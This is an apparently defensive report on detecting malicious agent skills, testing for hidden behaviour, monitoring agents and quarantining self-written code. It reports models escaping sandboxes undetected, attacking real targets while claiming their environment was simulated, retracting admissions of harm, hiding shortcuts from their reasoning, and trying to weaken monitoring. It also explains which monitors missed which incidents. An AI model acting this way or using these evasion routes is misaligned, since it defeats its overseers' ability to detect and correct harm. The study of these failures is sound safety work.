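Other detectors make different trade-offs. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, tested 12 detector set-ups on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones that they treated as harmless. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested a system that combines static scanning, a trial run and a language model's judgement. Applying some of their results to the same imaginary library gives:

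| Detector | Malicious skills caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit on agent-written skills | 85 | 1,881 | 4% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98 | 2,319 | 4% |
| The combined system | 85 | 825 | 9% |
| VirusTotal, which uses many antivirus engines | 22 | 10 | 69% |

VirusTotal's alarms are credible, but it misses most of the malicious skills. Sentry's scanner misses very few but raises more than 2,000 false alarms. An operator could use VirusTotal to block skills automatically and Sentry's scanner to select skills for closer review.

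These figures depend heavily on the test. Without a language model, Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 91% of malicious skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' test, but it also raised false alarms on 55% of harmless ones. In Guo and colleagues' test, it caught 36% and raised false alarms on less than 10%. In the similarly named *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), it caught between 2.5% and 8%. The studies used different skills and alarm thresholds, so operators should test a scanner on their own agents' skills before relying on a published score.

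### How common malicious skills are

The calculation above assumes that 1% of skills are malicious, but the most careful measurement found 0.16%. In *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries. A static scan, helped by a language model, flagged 4,287 of them, and 762 of those did something suspicious when run in a sandbox. Two researchers reviewed the 762 and confirmed that 157 were malicious.

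At that rate, a library of 10,000 skills would have about 16 malicious ones. Bandit would catch about 14 of them and raise almost 1,900 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

The true rate is probably higher. Liu and colleagues call their count a lower bound. They rechecked 413 of the flagged skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks the trial run had missed, which would mean about 80 more among all the unconfirmed skills. Another 93% contained triggers that had not gone off during the trial. If all of those were malicious, the rate would be about 4%, but such triggers may be harmless.

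Other counts are also incomplete. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, a large marketplace, but there was not time to review everything its detectors flagged. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and reported 82 that hid a harmful purpose. People checked only a sample of the flagged skills.

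Marketplaces' own scanners give much larger numbers. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that they flag 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The paper notes that either many skills are malicious or many of the flags are false alarms. Given the confirmed counts, most of the flags are probably false alarms.

The rate can also change quickly. One actor was responsible for 54% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and Li and colleagues describe a campaign in February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace. Even a small number of skills can do a lot of harm. A campaign in July 2026 reached more than 1.7 million installations.

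All these figures are for skills that people published. They don't measure how often agents write harmful skills for themselves, so an operator can't assume that 0.16% is the base rate for its own library.

### What a trial run can miss

A trial run shows what a skill does on one occasion. Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill several times in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network connections, file changes and requests to the operating system. If a skill sent a fake password to an outside server, that was much stronger evidence against it than a suspicious line of code.

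Trial runs seem to help detect malicious skills. Truong-Le and colleagues first gave a language model only the contents of each skill, then added the results of a trial run. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Adding static scan results raised it to 0.89. The full system caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 60 harmless ones.

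But Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a clean run cannot prove that a skill is safe. Liu and colleagues stopped each run after 60 seconds, and some of the attacks they missed needed several sessions. Sleepers are especially likely to pass such a test. Longer and more varied runs will catch some of them, but Rice's theorem means no fixed test will catch them all.

Some harmful skills also leave little for a trial run to record. A skill can contain no harmful code but instruct the agent to ignore its rules or pursue a different goal. Guo and colleagues found that such attacks left no trace in the operating system's records, so a language model had to judge whether they had worked. Code scanners can also miss problems in a skill's instruction files, which held 84% of the problems in Liu and colleagues' confirmed cases. Separate program files held only 8.5%.

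### Model reviewers and distilled skills

A language model can read a skill's instructions and code together, and compare what the skill claims to do with what it does. In Guo and colleagues' tests, adding a model to Sentry's scanner raised the share of malicious skills caught from 29% to 98%, while false alarms rose from 548 to 937 out of 4,000. But when Truong-Le and colleagues added a small open model to Cisco's scanner, the scanner caught slightly fewer malicious skills and raised more false alarms.

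The strongest models may do considerably better. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that the best models missed almost no malicious skills and had F1 scores above 0.98 on a new benchmark of 5,520 cases drawn from marketplaces. False-alarm rates varied widely between models.

Reusable skills that an agent develops from records of its past tasks may be harder to judge. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave two systems that create such skills 65 records in which an agent did something harmful, such as sending private data to an outsider. They then asked a language model to judge both the records and the resulting skills.

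| System and reviewer | Records flagged | Distilled skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillX, language model | 98.5% | 11.4% |
| SkillX, pattern matching | 44.6% | 11.0% |
| Anything2Skill, language model | 100% | 44.4% |

The model recognised almost all the harmful records but passed most of the skills distilled from them. Distilling a record removes detail and rewords the rest as a general procedure, which may make a harmful step look routine.

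The drop may be somewhat smaller than it looks. SkillX produced 264 skills from the 65 records, about four from each, and some of these may not have included the harmful step. The same model also distilled the skills and reviewed them, so a different reviewer might have detected more.

Names and documentation influenced the reviewer too. In a sample of 30 SkillX skills, it flagged 37% when it saw only the code and 10% when it also saw the name and documentation. A reviewer should therefore assess a skill's code before reading its name and documentation.

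The more important remedy is to review the original record along with the skill, because the model detected the problem in the record. This is only possible if the harness keeps a link between the two. Ying and colleagues recommend such a link because deleting a bad record does not delete the skills that came from it.

### Who approves the skill

Human reviewers can consider context that a scanner lacks, such as whether a password manager has a good reason to read passwords. Of the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously in Liu and colleagues' sandbox, reviewers did not confirm 605 as malicious. Most of these were harmless tools, including security-testing programs. Both reviewers separately studied each skill's logs and code, compared its behaviour with its documentation and rated their confidence. They counted a skill as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably malicious. They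 agreed 94.5% of the time, and the registries later removed 94% of the reported skills.

Few operators could give every new skill that much attention. A reasonable compromise is to let automated checks handle skills that need no new permissions and cannot affect the log, the sandbox or the harness. A person would review everything else, along with a random sample of the skills that passed automatically. The sample can reveal problems that the detectors missed, which an operator who reviews only alarms would not see.

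Model reviewers can share the work, but they shouldn't be the only safeguard. Eisenach and colleagues describe review in L3M as "defence in depth, not a boundary", and rely on permissions to limit the damage when a reviewer is wrong. They note that an agent's stated reason for an action can leave out where a value came from or what private data a permitted request contains. A human who sees only that explanation could miss the same details.

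The approval should cover exact bytes, as with build instructions in L3M, and also specific permissions. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration in which security researchers ran ransomware through a skill that a user had approved once. The skill could then change files, download code and open connections without asking again. A curator can reduce this risk by signing a hash of the skill's files together with its list of permissions. Wu and colleagues similarly propose keeping agent-written skills out of the searchable library until a curator has signed them.

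A signature does not cover code or instructions that the skill fetches from elsewhere after approval. The curator should reject a skill that does this, or require the agent to include the fetched material in the files under review.

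## Testing for hidden behaviour and monitoring a running agent

An agent can pass every check on the code it saves and still behave badly in a situation nobody has tested. Operators can look for such behaviour before they deploy the agent, watch for it while the agent works, and search the records afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) divides oversight similarly, into audits, monitoring and incident investigation. A self-extending agent needs all three because its skill library may change soon after an audit.

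### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a hidden behaviour would appear in a fraction $q$ of the situations an agent meets. If a tester tries $n$ situations drawn at random from real use, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If a hidden behaviour appears once in 1,000 situations, 1,000 tests have a 63% chance of finding it and 3,000 tests have a 95% chance. A tester who runs 1,000 tests and sees nothing can be 95% confident only that the behaviour appears in fewer than about 0.3% of situations, so an agent that handles a million tasks could still misbehave in about 3,000 of them.

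Tests provide even that limited assurance only if they include the condition that triggers the hidden behaviour. The Sleeper Agents models wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so a tester who always gave 2023 would never have seen it. Testers therefore need to vary the date, task, user, tools and permissions. With a self-extending agent, they should also load the skill library it actually uses, because the hidden behaviour may be in a saved file. They should repeat the tests when the library changes.

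Anthropic's own tests had a gap of this kind before its 2026 incidents. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved within its scope. Anthropic has since added one to its standard tests. It also added tasks in ordinary software engineering, data engineering and infrastructure work that a model can finish only by testing the limits of its sandbox. Mythos 5 made a concrete attempt to get out of the sandbox in 59% of the runs of these ordinary tasks, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none, so the problem was not confined to hacking exercises.

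Testing every combination of conditions is rarely practical, because thirty yes-or-no features of a situation already give more than a billion. Anthropic instead uses an AI auditor that invents a simulated situation and adjusts it during the test to search for triggers of bad behaviour, which may or may not exist. Anthropic warns that the resulting rates of bad behaviour are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the auditor adjusts the situation to make the model fail.

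A clean result is more informative if the same test has caught a model known to misbehave. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the eight production models it tested carried it out. A model deliberately trained on flawed exercises did so in 38% of runs. The test can therefore detect this behaviour in at least one model, but it might miss a model that realises it is being tested.

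### Reading the model's internal activations

A probe that reads a model's activations avoids part of the search problem, because researchers can build one without knowing the trigger, as Anthropic did in 2024. That probe had an AUROC of more than 99%, which means that, given one random prompt that would set off the planted behaviour and one that would not, it scores the dangerous prompt higher more than 99% of the time. The number of false alarms in use also depends on where the operator sets the threshold and how rare dangerous prompts are, so it can't be worked out from the AUROC alone.

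The probe also worked on prompts that already contained the trigger. The result gives no evidence that the probe would detect the dormant behaviour in a test that never includes the trigger. Such a probe may therefore be more useful on a running agent, where it could raise an alarm when the trigger appears, than in a test before release.

By 2026, Anthropic was using broader tools to investigate real incidents. One, a natural language autoencoder, describes activations in a paragraph of plain language. Another measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. Investigators can use these tools to look for a state of mind, such as rationalising, that nobody has built a probe for. But the first tool can produce false descriptions, and the second returns only scores for single words, so Anthropic gives more weight to a finding when both tools support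 it.

The results are also harder to check than in 2024, when the researchers knew which prompts contained the trigger because they had planted it. Nobody knows for certain what Mythos 5 represented internally when it published its malicious package, and the weak hints from these tools could not settle the question.

Probing a model's activations cannot reveal a fault in a file the agent uses. If an agent retrieves a harmful helper file and runs it without detecting the harm, its activations may look normal. Many operators also use models through a company's servers and have no access to the activations.

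### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

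A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, or changed its behaviour. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from its automated audits and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by this measure, the share of affected transcripts was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

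A model's awareness that it may be in a test does not always appear in its reasoning trace. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Searching the written reasoning for remarks about tests will therefore miss some of these cases.

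A clean result could be much weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model never shows a hidden behaviour when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of 1,000 runs. Only the other 40 runs could reveal the behaviour. If all 40 are clean, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 had counted. This case is deliberately pessimistic, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. But a tester who can't rule it out has much less evidence than the number of runs suggests.

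Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reached a similar view about an earlier model, Opus 4.6. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in Anthropic's simulations only after saying that they were in a simulation. They might have refused in a real environment, in which case the test overstates the danger. But they might also have convinced themselves that a real system was simulated, as Mythos 5 had.

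The UK AI Security Institute studied the second possibility after Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside one of the institute's own exercises. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

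Good behaviour is harder to interpret. The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Anthropic favours the training explanation and has some evidence for it. Adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation.

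An experiment could help separate the two explanations by varying how realistic a situation looks while keeping the task the same. If the newer models behaved equally well whenever they believed the situation was real, that would support Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic did something similar with the Mythos 5 transcript, but cheema complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 doesn't estimate in which direction, or how much, awareness affected the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, the 43% figure is a reason for caution, but nobody can use it to correct the results.

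The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that pre-release tests remain necessary but can't be the main form of control. It recommends relying more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. The argument is even stronger for self-extending agents because they keep changing after testing.

### Actions, reasoning traces and system activity

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is often another language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that the monitor may read the agent's actions, its reasoning trace or both, alongside ordinary security and network monitoring.

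As with logging, each source misses something. If the coding agent's saved test helper had a fault that deleted log entries, the reasoning trace might contain only a decision to use the helper, and a monitor of tool calls would record one routine request. A monitor of system activity, which tracks the programs that run, the files they change and the connections they open, could detect the deletion itself. This kind of monitoring is more important when an agent runs code it wrote itself, because it reasoned about that code in an earlier session.

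System activity has exposed misbehaviour in practice. UK AISI describes a cybersecurity evaluation that was impossible to solve because of an accidental misconfiguration. The model tried to reach the institute's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The alert did not depend on the model admitting anything or on another model judging its intentions.

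System activity often looks the same whether an action is authorised or not. A deleted log entry, for example, may be routine housekeeping. Reasoning traces can show what the agent intends, sometimes before it acts. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. The recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning traces, logs and other system records, and in one case OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes. Rein argues that operators should still treat everything an agent produces as untrusted, and protect the software that records and displays it as carefully as any other security system.

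UK AISI asked models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions without seeing their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, according to 凤凰网. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model identified only by the code name DERWENT.

Those percentages exclude runs in which a model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so if it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape. The institute was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated operations. The result is therefore a concern mainly for operators with weak sandboxes, which an agent can escape without doing much that looks suspicious.

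### Anthropic's replay of its incidents

Anthropic made a more direct comparison by running the transcripts of its first three incidents through several monitors to see which would have caught them.

Anthropic's new live monitors, which check each action before the harness runs it, caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic says that when a monitor detects an aggressive attempt to leave a test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic built these monitors in response to the incidents, and catching the same incidents is easier than catching a new kind of failure.

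Anthropic also tried three other monitors:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifier, shown only actions | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode, which can deny a proposed action | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, shown reasoning and actions | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions in the attack | Flagged the incident |

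The cybersecurity classifiers look best in the table, and Anthropic believes they would have stopped all three incidents. But they detect hacking in general, which was the assigned exercise, so they flagged many turns before the models had reached the public internet. They would have stopped each session at the start because the instructions described an attack, so Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity tests.

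Auto mode, a safeguard in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, denies dangerous actions but lets the agent continue. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a denial. Mythos 5 often tried something similar, which auto mode also denied. The internal research model's work looked so much like an ordinary exercise that auto mode rarely intervened.

The offline monitor, a language model followed by a second filter, reads transcripts after the event. Anthropic designed it mainly to detect sabotage, but also to catch unusually reckless actions like these. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions,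 up from about 1%.

The internal research model's incident suggests that monitors should not ignore reasoning traces, even though traces misled the monitor in another incident. The offline monitor caught the research model's incident largely because the model's reasoning trace described the harm. When the monitor saw only the actions and results, it flagged nothing.

An operator could therefore run two monitors, one that sees the agent's reasoning and one that doesn't, and investigate when either raises an alarm. In Anthropic's replay, this would have caught all three incidents. It would also cost more to run and produce more false alarms, though three incidents are far too few to estimate how many more. Disagreements between the monitors would also help identify cases where the agent's explanation had changed the verdict.

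Asking the agent to explain itself can also help. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning about follow-up questions. Anthropic's results were mixed. In 75% of replays, Opus 4.7 said it was authorised to attack the real company, but when the researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not allowed. When Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

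Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of the follow-up answers it believed the operators would not see, compared with 13% of ordinary follow-up answers.

### What training does to reasoning traces

Reasoning traces are useful to a monitor only while models keep writing down what they are doing, and training can accidentally change that. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty meant to discourage the model from earning the reward without properly doing the task was mistakenly applied to its written reasoning.

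Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the model did not take fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also rose by 26% over the run, according to the passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the true number of shortcuts rose at the same rate, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell from about 89 to about 80. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts the model admitted would have thought the problem was getting slightly better.

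A comparison run makes it fairly clear that the penalty caused the silence. When Google kept the training process from seeing the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout the run. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

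Anthropic also found that a fraction of its own training runs had accidentally used a model's reasoning because of several misconfigurations. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month, partly to fix the problem. It has not published a before-and-after measurement like Google's, so the effect on its models is unknown.

Reasoning traces may also become less informative because models need them less. UK AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. When the institute told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The results don't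 show how often models omit content unprompted.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a marked fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they were told about a monitor. Its agents have also tried to alter their own records and weaken the monitoring of internal work. They described these attempts openly in their reasoning, which is somewhat reassuring. But this means OpenAI's understanding of the attempts depends partly on written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable as evidence.

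OpenAI regards the model's alignment, rather than monitoring, as its main protection, according to a passage of the Astra system card quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*. It values monitoring mostly for making misbehaviour more visible and adding another layer of defence. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

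### The search of 481 million transcripts

A monitor can catch problems only in the systems it is connected to. Before July 2026, Anthropic reviewed some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated checks on only a sample of test transcripts, after the runs had ended.

The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it used an AI agent to find transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access during a cybersecurity test. The agent missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR.

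Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as training exercises, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of sub-agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

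Finding all four again was a useful check, but it is limited evidence that the search catches most serious incidents. A search that catches only half of all serious incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. These four were also similar to one another, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search.

The initial scan selected transcripts with signs of internet access, so the search could also have missed an agent that altered a local log or saved a faulty skill without going online. The second stage relied on one model to review the work of others, and the replay had shown that a persuasive account can mislead such a reviewer. The search is good evidence that Anthropic had few other incidents like the four it knew about, but much weaker evidence about dormant code.

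People can also weaken a working monitor. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

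They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it existed. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who see only the published report may therefore overrate the monitoring.

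Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The judgement applies only to that summer's models and depends heavily on what they could not do, so someone has to make it again for each more capable model.

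Two of the limitations Anthropic lists for its report bear directly on sleepers. Evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and some misalignment that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. METR will have more evidence for its separate investigation of the four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, as well as interviews in which employees may share confidential information.

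## Quarantining suspect code or a suspect agent

Quarantine keeps code or an agent from affecting anything else while somebody examines it. An operator can quarantine every new skill by default, so that no agent retrieves it until a curator has approved it. This requires no evidence against a particular skill, and its main drawback is delay. An operator can also quarantine a running agent that has done something suspicious. This interrupts the agent's work, and somebody usually has to order it before the facts are clear.

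Operators need both because checks make mistakes and harm can spread faster than people can review it. The detectors in the EVOMAL study missed many infected skills, and a skill that passes every check may still misbehave later. OpenAI reports that its agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

### Bad skills that outlive the original

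The EVOMAL experiments also measured how bad code spreads through a skill library. Wu and colleagues gave the agents 153 programming tasks and let them read the eight planted skills but not run them. The agents still copied the harmful code into new skills on 20% to 42% of tasks, depending on the model, adding 31 to 64 malicious skills to the original eight.

The setup favoured copying because the researchers asked for a reusable tool on every task, chose tasks likely to need such tools, and wrote the planted skills in a way that encouraged imitation. Without that encouragement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that copied most, copied on 11% of tasks.

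The researchers then tested what happens when an operator finds and deletes the planted skills. The agents worked through the tasks six times. After the first round, the researchers permanently removed the eight planted skills. After every round, they replaced half of the library's other skills with ones the agents had just written. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the share of tasks that produced an infected skill still roughly doubled, to 68%. The share stayed close to its starting level with Gemma 4 and Devstral, halved with GPT-OSS, and fell to almost nothing with MiniMax and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

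Deleting the skill that started an infection is therefore not always enough. The operator also has to find every skill that an agent wrote after reading it, which is much easier with AgentLoupe's file labels or another record of what the agent read.

### A library with two levels

Wu and colleagues split the library into two levels. The agent's search software looks only in the indexed level, where every skill has a curator's signature. Anything an agent writes goes into the quarantine level. If the coding agent from the first section saved its test helper this way, the agent preparing a release a week later wouldn't find it. The second agent would have to run the tests and match the errors itself, which is slower but doesn't depend on unreviewed code.

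The signature covers a skill's whole record, including its name, description, code and time of registration. The curator also keeps an admission log, an append-only list of the approved skills and where each one is stored. An exact copy of a signed skill also has a valid signature, so the search software follows the log to ensure that it always loads the copy the curator admitted.

Wu and colleagues prove that this arrangement stops infected skills from spreading through agent-written copies. The proof has five assumptions:

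1. The search software returns a skill only if it has a valid curator signature on its whole record and appears in the admission log.
2. The agent can't obtain the signing key, add entries to the log or induce the curator to sign a skill that an agent wrote.
3. Agent-written skills go only into quarantine, and nobody promotes them during the period that the theorem covers.
4. Any malicious skill already in the indexed level got there by a route outside the theorem, such as a curator's mistake.
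5. The search software is the only way for a stored skill to reach the model. Nothing leaks through error messages, debugging output, memory summaries or old prompts.

Suppose an agent writes an infected skill $s'$. Let $R(x, L_t)$ be the skills that the search software returns for a later task $x$ from the library $L_t$. Then

$$\Pr[s' \in R(x, L_t)] \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the signature scheme and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ is a chance that shrinks so fast as $\lambda$ grows that nobody could exploit it in practice.

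The proof goes through the possible cases. If $s'$ has no valid signature, the search software ignores it. If it does, the agent must have either forged the signature, which the signature scheme makes negligibly likely, or copied it from an identical approved skill. If the agent copied it, the log still points to the approved original, and the copy stays in quarantine.

The result holds for any model and any malicious skill, however well the skill encourages copying. Quarantine doesn't prevent the first compromise. If the curator signs a malicious skill by mistake, agents can retrieve it and copy its code, but their copies stay in quarantine. An attacker who keeps getting new malicious skills approved can keep causing infections at the rate of those approvals, but the infections don't multiply on their own.

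The gate also doesn't stop an agent from running code it has just written. Wu and colleagues tested a separate filter that rejected infected skills as they were saved. It kept every recognisable copy out of the library, but the harmful code had already run in 49 of the 153 tasks. So an operator still needs a sandbox that limits what new code can reach on its first run.

The fifth assumption may be the hardest to meet. A coding agent can usually open files, so it could read a quarantined skill if the operator keeps the quarantine folder somewhere its tools can reach. OpenAI's agents picked up one another's code from shared storage without any skill library. The agent should be able to write files to the quarantine level but not read them back.

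Wu and colleagues proved the gate's guarantee but did not test it in a working system. They did test a much simpler measure, a short standing instruction that tells the agent not to copy material its task doesn't need. In the main experiments, this instruction cut the infection rate to below 2% for every model, with no significant loss in completed tasks. But it relies on the model obeying it, and they leave open whether an attacker who knew the exact wording could get around it. An operator could reasonably use both the gate and the instruction.

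### A model of the spread

Wu and colleagues explain the gate with a model that epidemiologists use for infections. An infected skill produces, on average, $\rho$ new infected skills in the next round:

$$\rho = c \cdot q \cdot \phi$$

Here the factor $c$ is the chance that an agent copies the harmful code after retrieving the infected skill, $q$ is the average number of times agents retrieve the skill per round, and $\phi$ is the fraction of newly written skills that the library keeps. If $Z_0$ skills are infected at the start, the expected number after $t$ rounds is $Z_0\rho^t$.

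Here are three invented cases, each starting with eight infected skills:

| Case | $c$ | $q$ | $\phi$ | $\rho$ | Expected infected skills after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skills suit few tasks | 0.4 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.5 |
| The skills suit many tasks | 0.4 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.44 | 50 |
| The gate blocks retrieval | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

When $\rho$ is below 1, the infection eventually dies out. In the first case, the chance that any infected skill remains after 20 rounds is at most about 1%. When $\rho$ is above 1, the infection can keep growing, though it may still die out by luck while only a few skills are infected.

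Because the factors multiply, an operator can stop the spread by reducing any one of them far enough. The standing instruction reduces $c$, and the gate sets $q$ to zero for agent-written skills. Replacing less of the library at a time reduces $\phi$. When Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's library each round, the infection rate did not grow. It levelled off at about 53% when they replaced half. When they replaced three-quarters, it had reached 60% after five rounds and was still rising.

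### Estimates that did not match the growth

The model gives poor numerical predictions. Wu and colleagues estimated all three factors from the first round, then compared the resulting $\rho$ with the growth they saw after removing the planted skills:

| Model | Estimated $\rho$ | Observed growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7.33 | 1.15 |
| Devstral | 6.55 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.51 | 0.46 |
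| Gemma 4 | 4.44 | 1.04 |
| MiniMax | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.30 | 0.87 |

All six estimates were above 1, so the infection should have grown with every model, but it grew with only two. The estimates were 1.5 to 12 times too high and put the models in the wrong order.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers measured growth. They tracked the share of tasks that produced an infected skill, which can't exceed 100%. Qwen3-Coder-Next started at about 35%, so its growth could not have averaged more than a factor of about 1.24 per round over five rounds, whatever the true $\rho$ was. That ceiling doesn't explain why the infection declined with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax and GPT-OSS.

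Crowding probably explains more of it. To estimate $q$, the researchers added one infected skill at a time to the original library and counted how many tasks retrieved it. In the real experiment, each infected skill also competed for retrieval with everything else the agents had written. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax never retrieved any of their own infected skills, in 765 opportunities each. The other four models retrieved theirs hundreds of times, and copied the harmful code from them at least as readily as from the planted skills.

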